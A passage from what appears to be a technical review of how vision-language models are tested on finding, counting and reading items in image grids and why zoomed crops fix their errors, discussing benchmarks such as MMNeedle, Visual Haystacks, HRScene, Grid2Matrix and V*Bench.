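| Labels only | 8.2 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Gaps and labels | 8.6 | 18.7 | 20.5 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. Without them, Qwen2-VL 72B scored only slightly above chance. The labels don't make the photographs any clearer, so in many of the cases where adding them led to a correct answer, the model had probably already recognised the needle but couldn't work out its row and column. The layout also changed the ranking. Qwen2-VL 72B was slightly ahead of InternVL2 8B on the plain grid and slightly behind it on the grid with gaps and labels.

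Wang, Shi and colleagues left labels out of MMNeedle partly because labels would alter the images, but they acknowledge that labels might raise scores. The models' scores on 8 × 8 canvases may therefore understate how often they found the right photograph, although neither study tested GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro both with and without labels.

### The same search with separate images

A tester can avoid the grid by sending each photograph as a separate image. *Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) does this with questions such as "For the image with a truck, is there a dog?" The model has to find the only photograph with a truck and then check it for a dog. Some of the other photographs contain dogs, so a model that looks for a dog anywhere in the set will often be wrong. The answers come from COCO's object labels, and half of them are yes, so chance accuracy is 50%.

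| Images | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| 100 | 55.3% | 57.4% | 77.5% |

The detector in the last column is a specialised program that searches each photograph separately, first for the truck and then for the dog. Its accuracy also fell, because every extra photograph is another chance to mistake something for a truck. Having more photographs to search therefore explains some of the decline, but the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini fell far more than the detector's.

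The 50% floor makes the models' results look better than they are. If GPT-4o answers as accurately as it does with a single image whenever it finds the right photograph, and is right half the time when it doesn't, its scores imply that it found the right photograph in about 56% of the sets of ten and 16% of the sets of 100. These estimates are rough, but the first is far below GPT-4o's 97% on ten separate photographs in MMNeedle. Much of the difference is probably due to the clue, because an MMNeedle caption describes the photograph, whereas the truck in a Visual Haystacks question may be a small object in the background.

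Needles are even easier to find when they are text. Earlier tests used a sentence printed over an image as the needle, so they mainly measure reading, and Wu and colleagues point out that models had achieved near-perfect scores on them.

Sharma, Saxon and Wang (2024), in *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks*, compared showing a model images in a grid on one canvas with showing them one after another. They took questions from existing benchmarks, such as which cartoon character is on a cake, and added up to 35 unrelated images to the one the question was about. The model answers the original question in both formats, so it never has to give a row or column.

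Accuracy on many of the tasks fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, a pattern in which going from one image to four lowers accuracy by about as many points as going from four to 16. The decline appeared both with grids and with separate images, so shrinking the photographs to fit a canvas can't be the only cause. GPT-4V did better with the grid than with separate images on many of the tasks.

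Refusals complicate these results. Some commercial models scored below chance on multiple-choice questions because they often declined to answer. In a simpler test, models had to read one coloured handwritten digit hidden among photographs on a canvas. LLaVA-1.6, a small open model, beat GPT-4V at every grid size. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA-1.6 always guessing, while GPT-4V sometimes refused or listed several digits. When refusals count as errors, the scores can't establish which model was better at reading the digit.

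### Separating the causes of a wrong location

A model may name the wrong cell for several reasons, and a tester can remove each one with a different control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The photographs became too small | Keep the canvas within the model's size limit, or test one photograph alone at the reduced size |
| The other photographs distracted the model | Keep the canvas and the needle unchanged, and leave the other cells blank |
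| The caption fits more than one photograph | Give people the same task, or use a clue that applies to only one photograph |
| The model miscounted rows or columns | Print the numbers beside each photograph, or ask about its content instead of its location |
| The reply was in the wrong form | Count badly formed replies separately, and ask for the location of a photograph that is easy to find |

Photograph size matters most in MMNeedle's 8 × 8 setting. Wang, Shi and colleagues chose 256 pixels per photograph because, in their early trials, neither people nor models could recognise smaller COCO images well. But they also report that Claude 3's service shrank any image larger than 1,092 by 1,092 pixels. Claude 3 Opus therefore received each photograph on an 8 × 8 canvas at about 137 pixels wide, well below that minimum. Its chance-level score there doesn't show whether it could have found the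 right image among 64 clear photographs. Shrinking wasn't its only problem, however, because it scored only 12.3% on a 4 × 4 canvas, which fits within the limit.

Current limits on image size are high enough to avoid most of this difficulty. The newest Claude models would receive an 8 × 8 canvas at 1,932 pixels wide, or about 241 pixels per photograph. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B would receive it at full size.

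To separate the effect of distraction from that of cell size, the tester has to keep the cell size constant. Sending the photographs separately does this but also removes the grid. HRScene's other synthetic test keeps the grid and puts a single photograph among white cells. Testing the same target photograph in a white grid and in a full grid, with the same question, would show how much the other photographs reduce accuracy. HRScene doesn't provide this comparison, because the model answers a question about the photograph's content in the white-background test but gives its location in ComplexGrid.

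Ambiguous captions are a particular risk in ComplexGrid. If the needle shows a man with a tennis racket, its closest matches are likely to show other tennis players, and a short caption may fit several of them. When two photographs fit equally well, even a perfect model will be right only half the time. The description of ComplexGrid includes no check for this, and HRScene's human scores cover only its real-world questions, so it is unclear how far above 20.5% a careful person would score on the 10 × 10 grids.

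The tests with separate images handle ambiguity better. Wu and colleagues used object labels to make sure only one photograph contains the truck. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 list the five main things in each image and replaced images whose lists overlapped. They checked a sample by hand and found no ambiguous cases, but expect that a few remain.

Badly formatted replies can hide how well a model sees. When an MMNeedle request contains only one canvas, the first number in a correct reply is always 1, so index accuracy mostly measures whether the model follows the instructions. CogVLM-17B, an open model, gave that number in 0.8% of its replies on 2 × 2 canvases. Its exact accuracy of 0%, where chance is 25%, is therefore almost no evidence about its vision. IDEFICS2-8B, also an open model, often put "Answer:" before its reply. On 4 × 4 canvases without a needle, its score rose from 20.2%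 to 55.7% when the researchers' software ignored that word.

### Later models and other tasks

Newer models have improved at needle tests with long inputs. In *MMLONGBENCH*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on inputs of about 8,000 to 128,000 text and visual tokens in total. The longest inputs hold about 500 images. The needle tests include Visual Haystacks questions and tasks that hide text or images in web pages. From the shortest inputs to the longest, GPT-4o's combined needle score fell from 79.6% to 57.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 84.7% to 73.4%.

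The study also covers tasks closer to everyday use, such as answering questions about long documents. Judging by its scores, a needle test seems to be a poor substitute for testing those tasks directly. The table shows results on the longest inputs, in percent. In the retrieved-text task, the model identifies something in an image and answers a question about it from a large set of Wikipedia passages. In the classification task, it learns numbered categories from hundreds of example images.

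| Model | Needle tests | Retrieved text | Long documents | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 82.7 | 70.4 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 67.3 | 59.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.1 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 73.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.4 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.6 | 64.6 | 53.6 | 41.2 |

The needle scores separate the two commercial models from the open ones but help little in choosing among the open ones. The bottom three models are within two points of each other on the needle tests, but their classification scores span more than 60 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has the lowest needle score in the table, yet it beats the larger Qwen model by 14 points on retrieved text and trails it by 32 on classification. Wang, Yu and colleagues likewise conclude that performance on any single task poorly predicts how well a model handles long inputs in general.

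The newest models in these five studies belong to the Gemini 2.5 generation of 2025. The scores on photograph grids come from even older models and probably understate what current models can do. GPT-6.1's perfect recall in Shi and colleagues' symbol search also suggests this, but matching copies of a symbol is a different task from matching a written caption to one of 64 photographs.

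## Position in the picture, patch boundaries and grids of cells

HRScene's WhiteBackground test checks whether models do equally well in every part of a picture, without the look-alikes and row counting of ComplexGrid. There was already reason to doubt that they do, since Qwen-VL-Chat had read a printed number far more accurately in some positions than in others.

### One photograph on a white grid

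Zhang, Zheng and colleagues took 500 photographs, each with a question, from VQAv2, a collection of everyday questions about pictures. They placed each photograph in every cell of an otherwise white grid in turn, and asked its question each time. The grids range from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10, and each white cell is as large as the photograph. A 10 × 10 grid gives 50,000 questions per model.

Their measure, Regional Divergence, is the accuracy in the best cell minus the average accuracy over all cells. It is zero for a model that does equally well in every cell and 10 points for one that scores 90% in its best cell and 80% on average.

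| Model | Photograph alone | 3 × 3, average | 3 × 3, divergence | 10 × 10, average | 10 × 10, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84.1% | 84.5% | 5.6 | 84.6% | 9.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.9% | 84.2% | 5.3 | 79.9% | 10.6 |
| InternVL2 40B | 84.5% | 83.4% | 4.6 | 75.0% | 13.2 |
| InternVL2 8B | 68.7% | 66.1% | 24.7 | 53.4% | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.7% | 60.7% | 13.8 | 32.9% | 33.7 |
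| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 59.9% | 17.0 | 44.8% | 36.9 |

Average accuracy falls on larger grids partly because each photograph is smaller. InternVL's tiling makes a 4:3 picture 1,792 pixels wide whether it is one photograph or a 10 × 10 grid, so each photograph in the grid is only about 179 pixels wide. Regional Divergence largely avoids this effect because it compares cells within one grid, where the photograph is always the same size.

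Chance also inflates the divergence. The best of 100 cells scores highest partly by chance, so even a model with no preferred location would show some divergence. With 500 questions per cell and 85% accuracy, chance could account for up to about 4 of Qwen2-VL 72B's 9.6 points.

The largest values are also hard to believe. Adding the divergence to the average gives the score in the best cell, which for InternVL2 8B on the 3 × 3 grid is 90.8%. The same model scored 68.7% on the photograph alone, and white space is unlikely to add 22 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 10 × 10 grid, the published figures add up to an impossible 103.7%. The researchers may have picked the best cell separately for each question, which would inflate the measure but couldn't push a score above 100%. Location probably matters to these models, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

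### Is the middle worse than the edges?

Language models often use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at its beginning or end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report something similar for images. They grouped grid cells by Manhattan distance from the top left corner, which is the number of steps right plus steps down, so the cell in row 2, column 3 has a distance of 3. Averaged over 18 models, accuracy was high at short and long distances and low in between, and the dip was deeper on larger grids.

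However, a low average at a middling distance doesn't show that models do badly in the centre of the picture. On a 10 × 10 grid, the cells at distance 9 form a diagonal from the top right corner to the bottom left corner. Only two of these ten cells touch the centre of the grid, and two others are corners. Each end of the curve is based on a single cell.

The paper presents this curve among its ComplexGrid results. For WhiteBackground, the researchers found no location pattern common to all the models. They also describe accuracy on ComplexGrid as highest in the top left and falling gradually with distance from there, which is a slope rather than a U-shape. When they put the cells in reading order, row by row, they found no clear pattern.

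Schild and de Melo present their own finding, a usually small advantage for centred pictures over pictures in the top left corner, as contrary to HRScene's. Differences in design could explain the conflict:

- **The task.** ComplexGrid asks for a row and column. In the top left cell there is nothing to count, and a model that tends to answer with low numbers will often be right there. Schild and de Melo asked about the picture's content.
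- **The surroundings.** ComplexGrid fills the other cells with similar photographs, while Schild and de Melo left the rest of the canvas blank.
- **The distance moved.** On Schild and de Melo's smallest canvas, 1.5 times the picture's width, centring shifts the picture by only a quarter of its width. On a 10 × 10 grid, a photograph can move by nine times its width.
- **The positions compared.** Schild and de Melo tested two positions, so their result says nothing about the other three corners.

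WhiteBackground resembles their set-up much more closely than ComplexGrid does, and it produced no common pattern to contradict them.

When Rizzoli and colleagues moved a single object through a 9 × 9 scene, the cells with higher and lower accuracy were mostly scattered at random. Molmo, an open model, was least accurate in the top right corner when asked about shape or colour, but more accurate near the centre when asked about an object's sheen.

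Some bias may come from the vision encoder. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) investigates a centre bias in CLIP, the family of encoders used in LLaVA-1.5 and many other models. One suggested parallel is human vision, where people learn to look at the centre partly because photographers put their subjects there. But *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found that Long-CLIP, a related model, favoured content at the beginning and, less strongly, at the end when images were divided into seven segments.

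*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) concludes that the bias arises later, after the models have located the right content, which they do in every position. The researchers moved 20 key images through nine positions in a composite picture, then covered each of 400 small regions in turn to measure how much that region influenced the answer. In both models tested, the influential regions followed the key image wherever it went. These studies used different models and tasks, and they don't support any general rule about the best place in a picture.

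### Counting rows and columns

Grids of plain cells make it easier to study such errors, because a program can generate thousands of them with known answers. An early example, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), tested whether four leading models could count the rows and columns of a table. The tables had 3 to 10 rows and columns, on canvases of 500 to 2,000 pixels.

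On empty tables, the models counted both rows and columns correctly 34.4% of the time. Many wrong answers were off by one or two. Putting one English word in each cell raised GPT-4o's score from 26.1% to 53.0% and that of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 59.8% to 88.7%. The models also counted columns more accurately than rows (70.5% against 60.8%).

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with filled tables than empty ones. The words may also help by making each cell distinct, so a model can keep track of which cells it has counted. Row and column labels had a similar effect in ComplexGrid.

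### When cell edges meet patch edges

A model's accuracy on a grid can also depend on the exact width of a cell in pixels. Suppose a model receives images at their original size and cuts them into patches 16 pixels wide. The table shows where the edges between cells fall in a 6 × 6 grid of uniformly coloured squares. The positions are the same horizontally and vertically.

| Cell width | Image width | Edges between cells, in pixels | Edges inside a patch |
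|---|---|---|---|
| 48 px | 288 px | 48, 96, 144, 192, 240 | None |
| 56 px | 336 px | 56, 112, 168, 224, 280 | 56, 168, 280 |
| 64 px | 384 px | 64, 128, 192, 256, 320 | None |

With 48-pixel cells, each cell consists of exactly nine patches, three across and three down, so every patch has a single colour. With 56-pixel cells, the first edge between cells runs through the middle of the fourth patch, so that patch is half one colour and half another unless the two neighbouring cells share a colour.

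In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) measured what this does to counting. They asked models for the size of 6 × 6 grids with eight possible colours, using 1,200 images at each cell width. Accuracy dipped at multiples of 14 pixels, from 28 to 84, for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5. It dipped at multiples of 16 pixels for GPT-4.1-mini (32, 48, 64 and 80) and Qwen3-VL 30B (48, 64 and 80).

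The Claude results suggest that the encoder's patches, rather than the larger visual tokens, cause the dips in accuracy. Claude's tokens cover 28 by 28 pixels, but its accuracy also dipped at 42 and 70 pixels, which are multiples of 14 but not of 28.

Hu and colleagues attribute the dips to alignment, which they say erases the cue the models need. Alignment does remove the edges within patches, but neighbouring patches still have different colours, and a simple program could recover the grid from a list of those colours. The dips suggest that models depend heavily on contrast inside patches even though other evidence is available.

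The size of the dips depends on the test. The researchers chose eight colours because a larger palette lets a model take a shortcut, such as counting the distinct colours in one row, and a smaller one makes it guess at every width. The dips also become irregular or disappear if a service resizes every image to a fixed size, because the cell width in the file no longer determines its width in the image the model receives.

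Testing several cell widths avoids the misleading ranking that a benchmark with only one width could easily produce. Cells of 56 pixels would put a model with 14-pixel patches at a disadvantage against one with 16-pixel patches, and cells of 64 pixels would do the reverse.

Patch boundaries affect objects as well as grids. *ResVision* slid a 14-pixel pattern from the centre of one token's area to the centre of the next. The similarity between the encoder's output for a single token and its output for the original pattern fell from 1.00 to 0.68. Averaging the two neighbouring tokens raised the similarity to 0.80, so part of the missing information was in the other token.

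### Copying out a coloured grid

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can copy out a whole grid, whereas counting tasks require only one or two numbers as an answer. Each image is 512 by 512 pixels and shows a square grid of coloured cells. The prompt assigns a number to each colour, such as 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue, and the model must write the grid as rows of numbers. A top row of white, red and red becomes "0, 1, 1".

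The researchers varied the grid from 2 × 2 to 64 × 64 cells and the palette from 3 to 10 colours. Exact match is the share of grids copied without error, and cell accuracy is the share of cells copied correctly. The table shows cell accuracy with three colours, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
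| 6 × 6 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 71.2% |
| 9 × 9 | 65.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64.8% | 40.0% |
| 12 × 12 | 41.5% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 35.6% | 35.0% |
| 20 × 20 | 33.7% | 64.4% | 87.8% | 84.3% | – | – |
| 32 × 32 | 0% | 34.1% | 38.5% | 35.0% | – | – |

GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of the 6 × 6 grids perfectly and none of the 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Pro made no errors up to 12 × 12 and still copied 47.3% of the 20 × 20 grids perfectly. These models all have successors now, and the newest models may not fail until the grids are considerably larger.

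Exact match falls faster than cell accuracy because one wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong. If errors occurred independently, a cell accuracy of 99.2% on 144 cells would make 31% of grids fully correct. Gemini 3 Flash got 69.7% of grids fully correct, so its errors were concentrated in a minority of grids. Some of the exact-match figures for Qwen3-VL-8B can't be right. On 4 × 4 grids, an exact match of zero means every grid has at least one wrong cell out of 16, which limits cell accuracy to 93.75%, yet the paper reports 96.6%.

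The bottom row of the table should also be read with caution. GPT-5-mini's 0% is far below chance, which suggests that the scoring software couldn't read its answers and gave them zero. Some answers may also have been cut off, because the test limited them to 2,048 tokens and a 32 × 32 grid needs 1,024 numbers plus the punctuation between them.

Lack of space in the input doesn't explain the errors on the smaller grids. In a 9 × 9 grid, each cell is about 57 pixels wide, or 1.8 visual tokens for both open models. *ResVision* found that a model's counting failed completely once objects outnumbered tokens, but here there was more than one token per cell.

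### What the encoder retains

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the vision encoders of the two open models separately to find where the models lose information about the grid. They kept each encoder unchanged and trained a probe, a small network, to predict each cell's colour from the encoder's output before the step that merges neighbouring patches.

| Grid | InternVL3.5-8B encoder | Qwen3-VL-8B encoder |
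|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | 98.8% | 72.3% |
| 64 × 64 | 69.3% | 54.8% |

Both full models were close to guessing on 12 × 12 grids, while the probes recovered all or nearly all the cells in grids with seven times as many cells. The researchers call this gap "digital agnosia", after a neurological condition in which people can see an object but not recognise it.

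The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 8,000 labelled grids, whereas the full models had no training examples for the task. The probe also reads the output for each location directly, so it doesn't need to keep track of which cell it is reading. The results show that the encoder's output contained the cells' colours, but not whether the merging step lost that information or the language model had access to it and failed to use it.

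The pattern of errors suggests that much of the problem is that models lose their place in the grid. The two open models became less accurate towards the right and the bottom of the grid, though their accuracy partly recovered in the last rows. GPT-5-mini remained fairly accurate only in the top left corner of the larger grids. GPT-5.2's errors on 20 × 20 grids formed horizontal stripes, which the researchers attribute to the model losing track as it moves from one row to the next. In this task, a cell's position also determines when the model writes it down, so low accuracy in one corner may be due to the length of the answer rather than poor vision. WhiteBackground doesn't have this problem because its answers are short.

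Adding colours had opposite effects on the probes and the full models. On 6 × 6 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B's cell accuracy rose from 69.6% with three colours to 82.2% with ten. On 64 × 64 grids, its encoder's probe accuracy fell from 54.8% to 28.6%. More colours give the probe more classes to distinguish, but they may also create landmarks that help the full model track its position in the grid, as adding words to an empty table does.

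Larger models didn't reliably close the gap. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has the same encoder as the 8B version, raised cell accuracy on 12 × 12 grids to 62.4%. InternVL3.5-38B has a much larger encoder than the 14B version. The probe recovered more from the larger encoder, but the full model's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.6%.

Patch boundaries also affected the probes' accuracy. Both encoders divide the image into a 32 × 32 array of patches, so a 32 × 32 grid has exactly one cell per patch. Accuracy peaked at this grid size and again at 48 × 48, where three cells span exactly two patches in each direction. Cells entirely inside a patch were the easiest to recover, followed by cells touching a patch edge and then cells cut in two by an edge.

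This explains an apparent exception at 64 × 64. At that size, each patch holds four cells, one in each corner, so every cell touches two patch edges. Average accuracy was higher at slightly different grid sizes, such as 62 × 62 and 65 × 65, where some cells lie inside a patch without touching its edges.

Alignment helped the probes but hurt the models in Hu and colleagues' counting test. These results are compatible because the tasks need different information. A colour is easy to identify when it fills a whole patch, while a patch that straddles two cells gives direct evidence of an edge to count.

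Each encoder also had weak spots that stayed in the same places whatever the grid size or number of colours. In Qwen3-VL, several were present before its makers trained the encoder together with a language model. That training raised the encoder's accuracy on 48 × 48 grids from 57.9% to 72.3% but didn't remove all the weak spots.

### Counting and reasoning about emojis

EmojiGrid, a benchmark that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Counting*, replaces the coloured cells with emojis and asks questions about them. Software generates grids, typically of 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 cells, from a collection of 150 faces and a few other symbols. It records the content of every cell and uses templates to produce questions with known answers. The benchmark has 500 images and 29,339 questions, divided into three levels with three tasks each:

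- **Perception** covers locating and identifying emojis, recognising their attributes, and counting them.
- **Relations** covers spatial relations, connected shapes, and patterns such as symmetry.
- **Abstraction** covers emotional meaning, hypothetical questions, and questions that combine several clues.

Zhou and colleagues tested 25 models. Three people answered over 3,000 of the questions as a human baseline. The table gives scores in percent for the three perception tasks and for each level overall.

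| | Locating | Attributes | Counting | Perception | Relations | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.4 | 84.8 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 57.1 | 33.7 | 45.8 | 57.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.7 | 61.0 | 36.2 | 47.6 | 56.2 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 27.8 | 33.9 | 18.5 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 31.4 |

All 25 models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored higher on relations than on perception, and 23 of them also scored higher on abstraction than on perception. These results contradict the paper's statement that accuracy declines from perception to relations and again to abstraction.

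Perception scores are lower mainly because 58% of the perception questions involve counting, which was one of the hardest tasks for every model. Guessing may also raise scores on the other levels, since many questions have only two possible answers. The paper gives no chance score for each task. LLaVA-1.6 and DeepSeek-VL2, two of the weaker models, both scored exactly 54.07% on patterns, which could mean that each gave the same answer nearly every time. The three levels therefore don't reliably show which kind of thinking is hardest for models.

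Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within four points of people at locating or identifying an emoji, but 36 points below them at counting emojis, so its difficulty with counting can't come mainly from emojis that are too small to recognise.

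## Why a closer look turns wrong answers into right ones

A model that misses a detail in a full image often gets it right from an enlarged crop. On ZoomBench, for example, models scored much higher on crops than on full images. A common interpretation is that the crop gives models pixels they need but lack in the full image.

Zooming in can turn a wrong answer into a right one even when it adds no pixels, because it changes several things at once. It removes the object's surroundings, passes the region through the vision encoder again and usually gives it many more visual tokens. It adds pixels only if the software had shrunk the full image. Ge and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the V\*Bench photographs at full size, and it answered 79.1% of the questions correctly. When they added a crop of the relevant region, which contained no new pixels, its score rose to 93.7%.

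Researchers have proposed four explanations for such gains. Each implies a different minimum remedy.

| Explanation | What would be enough to fix the answer |
|---|---|
| The model lacked the pixels | A crop from the source image |
| The pixels arrived but had too few tokens | The same pixels, enlarged |
| The background interfered | The same pixels at the same size, without their surroundings |
| The model encoded the evidence but didn't use it | No new visual input, only a way to make the model use what it has |

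### Missing pixels

Shrinking an image destroys detail that no later step can restore. For example, if a photo is 8,000 pixels wide, Claude receives a smaller copy in which 10-pixel letters are less than 3 pixels tall, which is smaller than Claude Haiku 5.5 could read in the eye exam. A better language model or prompt won't make them legible.

The same can happen with objects. One V\*Bench photograph shows a spider on a sail. Ge and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL a copy with about one-seventeenth of the pixels, and the model identified the spider as a bird. It made the same mistake with a crop from that copy, even after they enlarged the crop. It recognised the spider only in a crop from the original photograph.

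Lost pixels must therefore explain some failures, though not the gains on photographs that the model already received at full size.

### Too few tokens on the pixels received

A model may receive enough pixels to show a detail and still misread it because the detail covers only one or two visual tokens. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) grouped 4,370 questions from TextVQA, the benchmark about text in photographs, by the share of the image that the answer text covers. They then added a second picture to the input, the smallest square crop containing the answer, resized to the model's input size. The table shows accuracy for text covering less than 0.5% of the image (small) and at least 5% (large).

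| Model | Small, no crop | Small, with crop | Large, no crop | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

The crop helped far more with small text than with large text, and the researchers conclude that small size causes the errors. But the crops came from the original photographs, so they could add pixels as well as tokens. They also gave away part of the answer, because a tight crop around the answer text contains little else. A model can succeed by reading out whatever the crop shows, without working out which sign or label the question refers to. This may be why three of the four models in the table did better on cropped small text than on cropped large text.

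Zhang and colleagues also measured the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer. To remove areas that attract attention regardless of the question, they divided the attention map for each question by the map for a general request to describe the image. In most layers of every model tested, the box around the answer received more attention than the average box of the same size, and about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The researchers conclude that the models find the right part of the image but fail to make out what is there.

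The paper's method, ViCrop, uses the model's own attention or gradients to pick a region, then crops it and adds the crop to the input. It requires no training. But the attention result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a region can receive more attention than average while other regions receive even more.

Thapa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dragonfly*, ran a cleaner test of whether enlarging helps without new pixels. They trained three versions of one model, each of which passes 576 visual tokens to the language model:

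- **Low resolution.** The software shrinks the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and encodes it whole.
- **Enlarged from low resolution.** It shrinks the picture to 336 pixels, enlarges it to 672, cuts it into four crops and encodes each one separately. It then averages neighbouring tokens to get back to 576.
- **From the original.** It resizes the original picture directly to 672 pixels and then follows the same steps.

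The three versions scored 21.6%, 52.4% and 56.6% on questions about charts, and 40.0%, 57.4% and 61.2% on TextVQA. Enlarging a picture that had already lost its detail thus produced 88% of the total gain on charts and 82% on TextVQA.

The language model always received 576 tokens, so these gains must come from the encoder and not from a longer input. The encoder processed four times as many patches and handled each quarter of the picture separately, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also compares models trained in different ways, so it shows what a design can learn to do, not why an existing model failed on a particular photograph.

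### Interference from the background

In *HiDe*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that zooming works mainly because it removes clutter. They separated the two parts of a zoom, enlarging and cropping, on V\*Bench. Enlarging whole photographs did not consistently improve accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and sometimes lowered it on questions about several objects. In one example, the model answered correctly from a crop but failed on the enlarged photograph, although the target was the same size in both.

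One experiment kept photographs at a fixed resolution and hid progressively more of the background in 100 steps. Qwen2.5-VL became steadily more accurate as more was hidden, although the target kept the same pixels and number of tokens. Trimming the blank areas, which reduces the total number of tokens, raised accuracy further, and adding more blank space lowered it.

The HiDe method builds a compact picture without the background. It uses the attention of the meaningful words in the question to find the relevant regions, then cuts them out and moves them closer together while preserving their relative positions. The model receives this picture along with the original. HiDe raised InternVL3-8B's V\*Bench score from 80.6% to 91.6%, while ViCrop raised it to 83.3%. On questions about the relative position of two objects, HiDe raised accuracy from 78.9% to 90.8%, while ViCrop lowered it to 75.0%,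 probably because a single crop can miss one of the objects.

The masking test is good evidence that surroundings matter even when the target stays the same. But blanking out everything except a bag also shows the model where to look, so the gain could come from less distraction or from not having to search.

The enlargement test provides little evidence about tokens per object, because enlarging a whole photograph also gives more tokens to the clutter. In the *ResVision* experiments, newer models did improve when the whole image was moderately enlarged.

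### Evidence that the model encodes but doesn't use

In the Grid2Matrix test, a small probe on the vision encoder's output could recover cell colours that the full model failed to report. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in photographs. The questions are about the colour, material or shape of an object, and a typical error is calling a red traffic light green.

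Researchers examined the visual tokens inside the language model of LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than 6,000 images. At each layer, they converted the object's tokens into a ranking of words and checked, for example, whether "red" ranked above other colours. A simple classifier combined the results from all the layers to detect whether the correct attribute was present, and a second classifier checked for the object itself. When both were detected and the model still answered wrongly, the researchers counted the error as a failure to use what the model had encoded. Such failures made up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

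A classifier can also find evidence that isn't there, so they calculated a lower bound. Let u be the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence, and q the share in which the probe found none. The researchers then made the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object, and measured how often the probe found none in those degraded images. Call that share d. They assume that when evidence really is missing, the probe reports none at least as often as it does on degraded images. Errors with missing evidence then make up at least (1 − u)d of all errors on their own, so

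q ≥ (1 − u)d, and therefore u ≥ 1 − q/d

For LLaVA, q is 15.6% and the published lower bound is 77.5%, which corresponds to d of about 69%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

These figures depend on what counts as encoded. The probe uses a box that people drew around the object and only has to decide whether a given attribute is present, while the model has to find the object and name the attribute unaided. An error in the "unused" group may therefore occur because the model failed to find the traffic light.

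One intervention suggests that the distinction is still useful. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

### Eight second looks at the same failure

These studies used different models, images and resolutions, and most report averages. An average gain can't show which explanation applies to a particular wrong answer. Ge and colleagues therefore tested all four explanations on the same failures.

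Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B answered questions from V\*Bench, ZoomBench and TextVQA. For the first look, each model received the whole image at one of several sizes. On V\*Bench and ZoomBench, the smallest size had about one-seventeenth of the source pixels, or roughly a quarter of the width and height. The largest was full size for the Qwen models and had about 36% of the source pixels for InternVL3.

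The study covers only failures that a zoom fixes. In each, the model first answered wrongly, then answered correctly and with some confidence after receiving a crop of the relevant region from the source image. It still answered wrongly when given a crop of a random region of the same size instead, a condition that excludes cases where any extra picture would have changed the answer. There were 2,753 such failures across all models, benchmarks and sizes.

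For each failure, the researchers kept the first look the same and tried eight second looks. The table shows how often each corrected the answer on V\*Bench and ZoomBench when the first look had at most half of the source pixels. The ranges cover the three models. The last column shows the results of the same operation on a random region.

| Second look | What changes | Fixed | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|
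| Repeat the region's existing tokens after the full image | Emphasis only | 4–9% | 1–4% |
| Keep only the region's existing tokens, with new positions | Other tokens removed | 13–25% | 7–14% |
| Keep only the region's existing tokens, with their old positions | Other tokens removed | 14–27% | 6–16% |
| Mask the background of the received image | Background removed before encoding | 23–38% | 9–15% |
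| Add a crop of the received image at the same size | Region encoded on its own | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Add a crop of the source image, shrunk to that same size | Region encoded on its own | 20–27% | 1–4% |
| Add a crop of the received image, enlarged | More tokens, no new pixels | 65–74% | 1–2% |
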